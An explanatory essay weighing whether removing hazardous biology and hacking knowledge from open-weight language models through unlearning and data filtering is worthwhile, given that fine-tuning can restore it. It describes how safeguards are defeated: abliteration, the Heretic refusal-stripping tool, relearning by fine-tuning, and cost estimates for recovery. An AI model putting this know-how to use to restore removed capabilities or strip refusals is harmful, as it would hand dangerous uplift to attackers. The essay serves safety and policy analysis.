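# Removing knowledge from AI models to slow misuse rather than prevent it

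## How knowledge is removed from a language model and how it returns

Knowledge removal is a safety measure for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer picks a body of hazardous knowledge (the target domain), such as the virology relevant to biological weapons, and produces a model that lacks it but keeps other knowledge (the retained domain). If the measure works, someone who gets past the model's refusals still cannot get the hazardous knowledge from it.

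A well-known weakness of removing knowledge from a language model is that anyone with a copy of the model can usually train the knowledge back in. Some researchers still consider removal worthwhile, because restoring the knowledge takes effort, skill and time that many would-be attackers don't have. Others regard the extra effort as negligible for anyone with a motive.

### Weights, and who holds them

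A language model consists of many numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. The Beijing company Moonshot AI places its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Pretraining sets the model's weights. A program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns about viruses as a by-product of getting better at predicting text about them, without anyone entering facts one at a time.

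Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make it refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use it just as effectively, on whatever data they choose.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's own interface. The developer keeps the weights, can screen what goes in and out, and can cut off a user. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of open models. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. Users can also strip out a model's refusals, which produces what is called an "abliterated"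 model. In a pilot benchmark described in CTC Sentinel, the group Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on such models.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So a developer who wants to release weights but worries about misuse has a reason to change what knowledge the model contains, not only what it will say.

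### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual reference method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes RMU as the most common baseline for testing how well removal survives tampering.

RMU works on the model's activations. As text passes through the network, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, and these activations are the model's internal representation of what it is reading. The method needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one to change, and two piles of text. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the target pile and Wikipedia articles as the retained pile. They then drew a random direction *u*, kept it fixed, and trained the changing copy to make this quantity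 small:

loss = average over target text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retained text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) stands for the changing copy's activations on token t at one chosen layer, and M₀(t) for the frozen copy's. The first term pushes the activations on target text towards the random direction, and the number c sets how far they move along it. Later layers have trouble processing such large, meaningless activations, so the answers degrade. The second term penalises any departure from the frozen copy's activations on retained text, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The training changes only three layers of the network.

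This method worked well by its own measures. The score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the knowledge being removed.

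### What the usual test measures

The hazardous-biology test comes from the same paper. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because its makers could not publish dangerous information to test for it, they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and discarded any that experts flagged as sensitive. This makes WMDP a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless knowledge that tends to go along with the hazardous kind.

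Some evidence suggests that scores on the public questions track more sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

WMDP measures recall of facts, not whether a model can plan a project, troubleshoot laboratory work or combine facts in the right order. Its makers say that a high score does not make a model unsafe. The multiple-choice format also lets models guess some answers without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone, and added a version that hides the options.

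Li and colleagues also held that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. That inference is reasonable for a model that was never trained on the material, but much less reliable for one that has been through unlearning, because the unlearning was meant to produce a low score.

### Filtering

Filtering leaves material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 papers on the target domain, then searched every training document for those terms. About nine in ten documents contained too few of the terms to matter and were kept without further checks. A classifier, a small model trained on examples labelled by experts, then read the rest and removed the documents that were actually about the target domain. The classifier used less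 than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document that the word search caught, about 8% of the total. Models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on the remaining documents showed no loss of ability outside biology.

A document filter must keep or remove a whole document, even if only two sentences in a page of harmless biology are risky. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep biology. Glarou and Jaggi borrowed that set-up. They filtered out the medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text.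 The removal withstood more fine-tuning than it did with filtering alone.

Companies have begun to filter the training data of models they release. Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). According to AsiaOne, the company says it has reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Li and colleagues warn that removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

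Filtering has two drawbacks that unlearning lacks. The developer must decide what to remove before an expensive training run, and a filtered model can still use the target knowledge if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. They add that if a search tool can find such passages, a person could search for them without the model.

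### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it alters only three layers. They designed it for closed models, whose users cannot access the weights, and left relearning in open models to future work.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested that suspicion in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They call knowledge removed if the weights contain no trace of it after unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed that date, the weights would look the same as they would if the organization had been founded in 1949. Knowledge is hidden if it is still in the weights but no longer shows up in the model's answers.

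To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them, researchers collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain the answers to the test, if the model got them right more often than chance, they must still have been in the weights.

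Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on some of the unlearned facts mostly restored the others. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that runs training in reverse on the target text, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. In every case where unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets some answers right. If the original model scored 65% on four-way questions, 88% of that would be about 57%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the recovery would be about four fifths.

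The result holds for facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones that matter here. Unlearning held up better when the researchers removed invented birthdays they had taught a model by fine-tuning, so experiments on freshly taught facts can make a method look more robust than it is. A model could also pass the test while still containing the facts, if each one were hidden in a different way. The test works only for isolated facts, not for skills such as coding.

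*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the experiment it describes, shows that a model can keep knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. The team trained one model on everything and a second, the oracle, only on harmless data. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, and trained a network with random starting weights to do the same. When they fine-tuned all three on the domain targeted for removal, the model originally trained on everything relearned it quickly, while the other two learned it slowly and at about the same rate.

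Two models can give the same answers but differ greatly in how much further training they need to acquire a piece of knowledge. The weights that support virology also support many other abilities, so an unlearning method that spares those abilities leaves most of the underlying structure in place. The method changes the link from that structure to the output, and a little fine-tuning restores the link. The essay's author suspects that no method that takes little computing will ever do better on a finished model. The experiment doesn't establish this, though no evidence so far contradicts it. The author favours training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs, which takes much more computing.

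Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of the field. They class RMU as suppression by design and conclude that methods meant to erase knowledge mostly suppress it too. In one finding they review, a model's activations on the "forgotten" text after unlearning were far from its activations on comparable text it had never seen. The two should have been similar if the knowledge were gone, so the model was still recognising the material and responding to it by failing.

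O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no hazardous content, was enough to undo circuit breaking. Like RMU, this method scrambles activations on target text. The fine-tuning did not change the filtered models, since they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

### Prevention and friction

Anyone who has a filtered model's weights can still teach it the target domain by training it on the kind of text the developer filtered out, given enough text and computing power. Filtering differs from unlearning in how much of each this requires.

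Prevention means that an attacker cannot get the knowledge from the model, while friction means that doing so takes computing, data, money, skill and time. Removal can come close to prevention when the model is available only through a company's interface. Li and colleagues point out that even if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again before serving the result. Once the weights are public, every known form of removal is friction, and it is still unclear how much it demands of attackers and which of them it stops.

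How much unlearning slows someone down depends on their skills and resources. A lone novice has no training in machine learning or in the target domain, and may only download a model and ask it questions. Even shallow unlearning could be enough to stop them, unless someone else has already posted a restored copy. A skilled small group can rent computing and run a fine-tuning job, but may be short of specialists, money or time. A state has its own laboratories and scientists. It has the resources for any recovery method discussed here, and probably has the least need for the knowledge in a public model.

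AI developers' warnings mostly concern the weaker end of this range. O'Brien and colleagues quote Google DeepMind on "harmful novice uplift", meaning dangerous help to beginners, and Anthropic on "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds".

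## The case that removal is worthwhile even when it can be undone

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applies an idea from physical security, the work factor, to computers. The designer of a safeguard compares the resources needed to get around it with the resources a likely attacker has. A safeguard that someone could defeat may still be good enough if the people likely to try lack the resources to do so.

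Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Typing them all at a terminal, at ten seconds a try, would take about 53 days, so the password is adequate against someone guessing by hand. It is useless against a computer that tries a million a second, which would go through them all in less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Many computer protections cannot be defeated by systematic work, so an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find a mistake in the program, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

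Knowledge removal fits the principle better in one respect, because fine-tuning is systematic work and researchers can measure the steps, data and money it takes. But they can only test the attacks they think of, and O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give a lower limit on what the worst attack could extract. The effort measured in such tests is therefore an upper limit on the effort needed to recover the knowledge, because somebody may find an easier way.

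When an attacker retrains a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer never finds out. Developers therefore can't borrow the approach, used in physical security, of reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them.

### The argument in steps

Researchers who favour removal don't say that it stops a determined attacker. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, write that filtering slows or deters adversaries "rather than blocking them outright". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that practical methods can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Put into steps, the case is roughly this:

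1. Once a model's weights are public, no known method makes recovery impossible.
2. Recovery takes computing, data, money, skill and time.
3. Some of the people who would misuse the model lack one of these, or won't spend it.
4. The missing knowledge would have helped those people, and they can't easily get the same help elsewhere.
5. Removal costs the developer and the model's legitimate users little.

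Conclusion: removal prevents more harm than it costs, so developers should do it, alongside other safeguards.

This conclusion holds only if some would-be attackers are capable enough to do harm with the model's help but not capable enough to restore the missing knowledge. Removal doesn't have to work against a state, or even against a skilled small group.

### Losing attackers at the first step

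Would-be attackers differ in skill and patience, so any extra work will stop some of them. Removal probably stops the most attackers at the start. Getting past a model's refusal to answer takes almost no skill. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight models that people have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download one. Disabling a filtered model's refusals achieves much less, because the model still lacks the relevant knowledge and someone has to train it on the target domain first.

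Doubling the training needed to restore the knowledge would not necessarily stop twice as many people. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights, almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more. A few thousand extra steps cost very little. This argument therefore depends much more on whether a person has to do any training at all than on how long the training takes.

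If someone posts a restored copy of the model, any attacker can use it and skip the training. This risk is especially high for some unlearned models, because fine-tuning them on harmless text can restore the knowledge. A company that adapts such a model for its own purposes and shares the result could release a restored copy by accident.

An attacker can also hand the work to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. Righetti and colleagues had someone with no background in biology use one to undo part of the filtering of a genetic model. They warn that safeguards that depend on programming being difficult may not last long.

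### Data as the scarce input

Even if an attacker can easily run more training steps, recovering the knowledge may still be difficult for lack of suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues believe that good data may become a key bottleneck. They attacked their own models with the ready-made collection of papers behind their filter's word search, but those papers covered only the harmless proxy topics. Collecting hazardous documents would probably take more expertise, and a beginner may not be able to tell which ones are any good.

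Righetti and colleagues estimate that the computing for AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. By comparison, the database of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades of scientific work.

The comparison shows that data can cost far more than computing, but expensive data isn't always hard to get. Scientists published those protein structures, so the next team to train such a model doesn't have to pay for them again. The data's availability is what matters to an attacker, regardless of what it originally cost to produce.

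Much of what a filter removes from a language model's training data comes from the public web, so the hard part of obtaining it is finding and sorting it. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the set of documents they had filtered out. Righetti and colleagues warn that AI agents could do some of the finding and sorting by gathering information now scattered across the appendices of papers.

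The argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that nobody has published in bulk, and weakest for textbook material. Even its supporters are unsure of it. O'Brien and colleagues say it is poorly understood how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to how well it works for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data holds attackers back.

### Time for other defences

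Delaying attackers is useful if other defences improve in the meantime. Righetti and colleagues recommend several that may hold up better than filtering. One is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check orders before filling them. Someone who has designed a virus on a computer still needs the physical DNA, and a coding agent is less useful for getting past that check. Governments could also oversee cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

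Developers of powerful biological models could also verify users' identities before giving them access, as banks do with customers. Righetti and colleagues also support a proposal to sort new biological datasets into tiers, with researchers needing accreditation and approval to use the most worrying ones. Restricting datasets would make removal more effective by keeping attackers from getting the material missing from the model.

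Having to retrain a model to restore the removed knowledge may delay a single attacker by days or weeks, which is far too little time for a government to make DNA screening compulsory. Removal can gain months or years only if the public has to wait that long for an equally capable model that still contains the knowledge.

How long removal keeps hazardous knowledge from the public depends on what other developers do. Open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The public would wait longer than the current lag if every developer of open models removed the target domain, but if one strong developer didn't, removal by the others would delay access only until that developer's next release.

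Somebody also has to use the extra time that removal provides. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that releases of advanced open models should be paired with investment in public institutions' ability to notice misuse and respond to it. Progress has been slow on one simple precaution, running biosecurity tests before releasing open biological models. More than 100 researchers have endorsed these tests, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran them for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

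Most of these defences, such as screening DNA orders, apply only to biology. For cyberattacks, the delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to find and fix software flaws.

### Adding imperfect layers together

Safety engineers often place several imperfect safeguards in a row, so an attempt that gets past one may fail at the next. Suppose three safeguards each stop 70% of attempts, and getting past one doesn't make an attempt more likely to get past the others. Then only 2.7% of attempts get past all three.

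The same people often get past several safeguards. Suppose that 20% of attackers can fine-tune a model, and that fine-tuning defeats both its refusals and its unlearning. Then 20% get past both safeguards, not the 4% that multiplying the two rates would give. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking covered some of each other's weaknesses, but that no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning when the attacker also gave the model relevant documents.

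Removal and DNA screening make a better pair. Skill at training models doesn't help anyone get a dangerous order past a DNA company.

Removal can also make identity checks more useful. A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone supplies, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could store the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

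### What removal costs the developer

In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours.

The strict filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those used in the final phase, when developers give a model more high-quality and specialised text. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed to 4.96%, because the classifier passed nearly half of the documents that the word search had caught. The tests that showed no loss outside biology covered general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

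O'Brien and colleagues used small models and stopped training them once they could answer half of the public WMDP biology questions. They warn that dropping so much training text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, though they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

Rathi and Radford's experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggest that filtering out medical knowledge becomes more effective as models grow. They calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing used for a document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth of that used for a token-filtered one. Filtering tokens also did less harm to knowledge of biology than filtering documents,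 for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Some researchers had worried that a model that knows little about a dangerous subject would be harder to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

The figure of under 1% doesn't include the cost of a failed filter. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. They also say that larger models, which learn more from each example, might need more thorough filtering.

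Legitimate users may lose the most from removal. CTC Sentinel argues that a system trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, because both come from the same competence. If so, removing the dangerous part makes the model worse at chemistry. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far shows that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence overlap.

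### What developers do now

Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues looked at companies that had mentioned filtering out harmful material and found none that gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

Moonshot has been more open than most about Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published a score for the model it released and for a version trained without the removal of cyberattack material. The scores, which Constantin reports, come from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

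| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

A sceptic can point to how little the removal achieved. The new model still gained 48 points over K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the removal, so about five sixths of the improvement in hacking ability reached the public. Anyone who wants a better hacking model can also download DeepSeek's model for free instead of retraining Kimi.

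A defender of removal can point out that the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack requires five such tasks in a row, and the attacker gets one try at each with the same chance of success each time, the probability of completing it falls from about 61% to 35%. The difference is much smaller if the attacker can keep trying.

The defender can also judge Moonshot by its stated aim, which was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot met that aim, because the removal put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. This is the best argument for what Moonshot did, but it only compares one release with what is already available and doesn't show that the released model is safe.

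None of these scores show how well the removal would withstand retraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If that is right, Moonshot left some material out of the later training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained a model from scratch without the knowledge. What K3 had already learned about hacking therefore probably remains in the new model's weights. K3 had learned a lot for an open model. On ExploitBench, a different test, the US standards agency NIST found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June 2026.

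Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, is another release with documented data filtering. Righetti and colleagues report that its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Outsiders know what was left out, so they can test how easily the model can learn it. The sequences are in public databases, so the need for data is only a weak barrier to restoring the knowledge.

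Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They suspect that success depends on how a developer filters, but companies often don't publish enough information to compare cases. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of for which anyone had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. For the others, the public had no measurement of how much work an attacker would need to do to overcome their safeguards.

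### What has to be true

The defence rests on claims that evidence could support or refute:

- Recovery costs more than a beginner or a small group is able or willing to pay, and will continue to do so as coding agents improve.
- A higher cost makes some attackers give up. They don't simply take a few days longer, switch to another open model or wait for someone to post a restored copy.
- The people who give up are ones the knowledge would have helped. Removal gains nothing by stopping a beginner who would have failed in the laboratory anyway, or an expert who already knows the material.
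- Developers can separate the target domain from knowledge that legitimate users need.
- Enough other developers of capable open models remove the same knowledge.

If the domains are hard to separate, removal has greater drawbacks but could still be worthwhile. If any of the other claims is false, removing knowledge from an open-weight model does little to prevent misuse, even if the drawbacks are small.

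## The case that the barrier is negligible for a motivated attacker

Critics of removal accept that undoing it takes some work, but they doubt that this matters to anyone serious about causing harm. Some of their best evidence comes from the researchers who build and test these safeguards.

### Extra training steps are cheap

The cost of restoring a model's missing knowledge has a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the training:

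recovery cost = F + m × n

F covers the skill, working code, access to chips and suitable documents that the attacker needs before training can start. Each of the n training steps then costs m. Researchers usually rate safeguards by n, but if m is tiny, a safeguard can withstand a hundred times as many steps and still add almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

Earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step run takes close to ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip. At that speed, 100 steps take about six minutes. The stronger safeguard therefore delays an attacker with a rented machine by one night. O'Brien and colleagues concede that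 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test, on models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as a chatbot learns to predict words. They trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the excluded proteins. Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing.

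F was close to zero in that experiment because the researchers already had the missing sequences in a tidy database. F may be much larger for a language model because of the data bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues expect. They note that the WMDP tests and their accompanying document collections cost more than $200,000 to make.

A longer attack also requires more text. The 10,000-step run used roughly 150 million tokens of distinct text, which the model trained on twice. An attacker with only a few documents could train on them repeatedly for just as many steps, but the model would probably learn much less. Maiwald and colleagues also qualify their low estimate for language models, noting that the attacker needs a suitable dataset and that some people may not know how to fine-tune a model.

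The critics are right that the computing power needed to restore the removed knowledge is a poor barrier. Data and skill may be better barriers, but if the restored model can be copied, only one person needs to have them.

### One restored copy can serve everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) made this argument about copy protection for music, films and software. It assumed that some users will always get hold of a widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that users will copy an item if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. If so, once one expert breaks the copy protection, everyone else can get the item without breaking anything.

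Biddle and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, called the worst systems "break once, break everywhere" because a method that defeats one device defeats them all. Their example was DVD encryption. The code for breaking it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing such tools a crime.

Open-weight models fit these assumptions well, since the developer gives the weights away with no copy protection. The only other requirement is a person who can restore the knowledge and is willing to post the result. Suppose 1,000 people can restore the knowledge, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of posting a copy. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

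Altered models appear quickly. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by November 11 an account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was advertising an "unrestricted" version. Someone had tried to alter the model within about a week, though the advertisement doesn't prove that the altered version works as described.

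Uncensored models, whose refusals somebody has removed, also spread widely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, though a few popular models raise that average, and the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. Hugging Face had flagged only about one in six.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on the site between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions that other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. The counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. Garcia and colleagues conclude that taking down an original does little to reduce supply, because the repackaged copies stay up under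 other accounts.

They also describe what happened when removing a model's refusals became easier. Until late 2025, this usually required some knowledge of the model's internal workings. Then a programmer published Heretic, a tool that does it with one typed command. The number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

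This evidence is seriously limited because nearly all of it concerns refusals, which people can remove without any documents about the target domain. The counts show that people readily share altered models, but not that anyone will restore missing knowledge and share the result. The closest precedent is in image generation, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite language models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks and shared.

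How widely a restored model spreads also depends on demand. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to goods with a mass market, excluding military, industrial and personal secrets. They expected sharing among small groups of friends to work very well for popular titles. If those groups were cut off from one another, they wrote, even easily broken protection would be "highly effective". Few people would want a model restored for bioweapons work, and its maker would have good reason not to advertise it, but many more would want one restored for hacking.

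People with good intentions may also publish copies of a filtered model with the missing knowledge restored. Filters catch some harmless material, so a biology student or a security tester may want the complete model and post it for others like them. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* asks people who build on filtered models not to restore the missing capabilities if they plan to publish the result, but nothing enforces that request.

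Two practical obstacles remain, hardware and concentrated distribution. About two fifths of the altered models that Garcia and colleagues found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. A restored copy of a model in the 3-trillion class would be free to download, but few people own the hardware to run it, and a beginner might struggle to set it up on rented machines. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform could disrupt much of the supply by acting against a few accounts. Hugging Face has acted inconsistently. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October it took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking, but left up other models from the same account.

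The shared-copy argument is strong for hacking and for any unlearned model that a little fine-tuning restores. It is weaker for a large model whose developer filtered specialised biology out of the training data, because whoever restores that knowledge has to find the data first and has little to gain by sharing the result.

### Attackers can use a different model

An attacker who wants a piece of knowledge has no reason to restore it in one model if another model already has it. The barrier is therefore only as high as the cheaper of two options:

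effective barrier = the smaller of (cost of recovery, cost of switching)

Switching to another free model costs almost no money, though the attacker loses some ability if the new model is weaker. In Moonshot's own comparison, DeepSeek's open model scored higher on hacking than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by that measure an attacker who switched to it would lose no hacking ability. GLM-5.3 is another option. Stokel-Walker describes a test in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request.

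The natural answer to the substitution argument is for more developers to remove the same knowledge, but this is hard to bring about. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy, points out that the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western companies increasingly keep their strongest models closed. An American rule about training data would be hard to enforce on most of the developers that matter. However, Moonshot's decision shows that a leading Chinese developer will sometimes remove material without such a rule.

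Substitution also works less well when the filtered model is the best one available. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as matching or approaching the strongest proprietary ones on coding, agentic and knowledge tests. On one test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An attack usually takes planning, programming and persistence as well as specialised facts, so someone who switches to a weaker model to get the facts may lose more than they gain.

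An attacker can get the missing facts from an older unfiltered model and paste them into a newer filtered one, which can then use them. The attacker has to know what to ask for, and the older model may answer incorrectly. But nobody can recall the models already in circulation, so even if every developer adopted filtering, it would protect only knowledge that no released model has yet learned.

Developers also use the substitution argument to argue that a release adds little risk. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

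That reasoning is sound for one release, but if every developer applies it in turn, small increases add up. If ten successive releases each score two points higher than the best open model before them, every developer can say its own contribution was minor, but the public ends up with a model that scores 20 points higher. Removal could slow that increase even if it doesn't affect the models people already have.

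### Who the barrier stops

Besides information, a biological attack requires materials, an equipped laboratory and long, difficult work in secret. Critics argue that anyone who can manage all that can also fine-tune a model, or pay someone who can. If so, removing knowledge from a model stops only people who would have failed anyway.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. Ten could do the laboratory work with a model's help, and 20 of the 100 could restore a filtered model. If the two skills were unrelated, about two of the ten could restore the model, and removal would stop the other eight. If all ten could restore it, removal would stop none of them. It would still keep the knowledge from 80 people, but none of those 80 could have done the laboratory work.

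So the argument depends on how far the skills overlap, and there is reason to doubt that they overlap completely. Biologists and machine-learning engineers train in different fields, and someone can be skilled in a laboratory without ever having rented computing hardware. Money doesn't guarantee the right knowledge either. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had funding and motivation but failed to weaponise anthrax in 1993 because it lacked expertise.

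The cult is the kind of group that a knowledgeable model might have helped, but it is less clear that removing the model's knowledge would have stopped it. A well-funded group can hire an engineer to fine-tune a model, and the engineer may not need to know what the model is for. The case shows that rich and determined attackers can lack biological knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to restore it in a model.

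According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Someone prepared to spend a year on laboratory work is unlikely to give up because fine-tuning takes an extra week.

Removal can also work against people who don't give up. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that a model fine-tuned on the missing data may end up somewhat worse than one that learned it during normal training. A beginner in biology would have trouble noticing the difference, so even a determined one might restore the model, trust its answers and fail because some of them were wrong.

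Hacking has no laboratory stage that stops unskilled people. If a model can carry out most of an attack by itself, people with no technical ability become dangerous, and they are the least able to restore the knowledge removed from it. The selection argument is therefore weaker for hacking than for biology, but the argument about shared copies is stronger.

### Removal as a reason to release

The last objection is that removing hazardous knowledge may make a company feel safe publishing weights it would otherwise have kept private. If the removal is easy to undo, publishing them leaves the public worse off than if the company had never tried removal.

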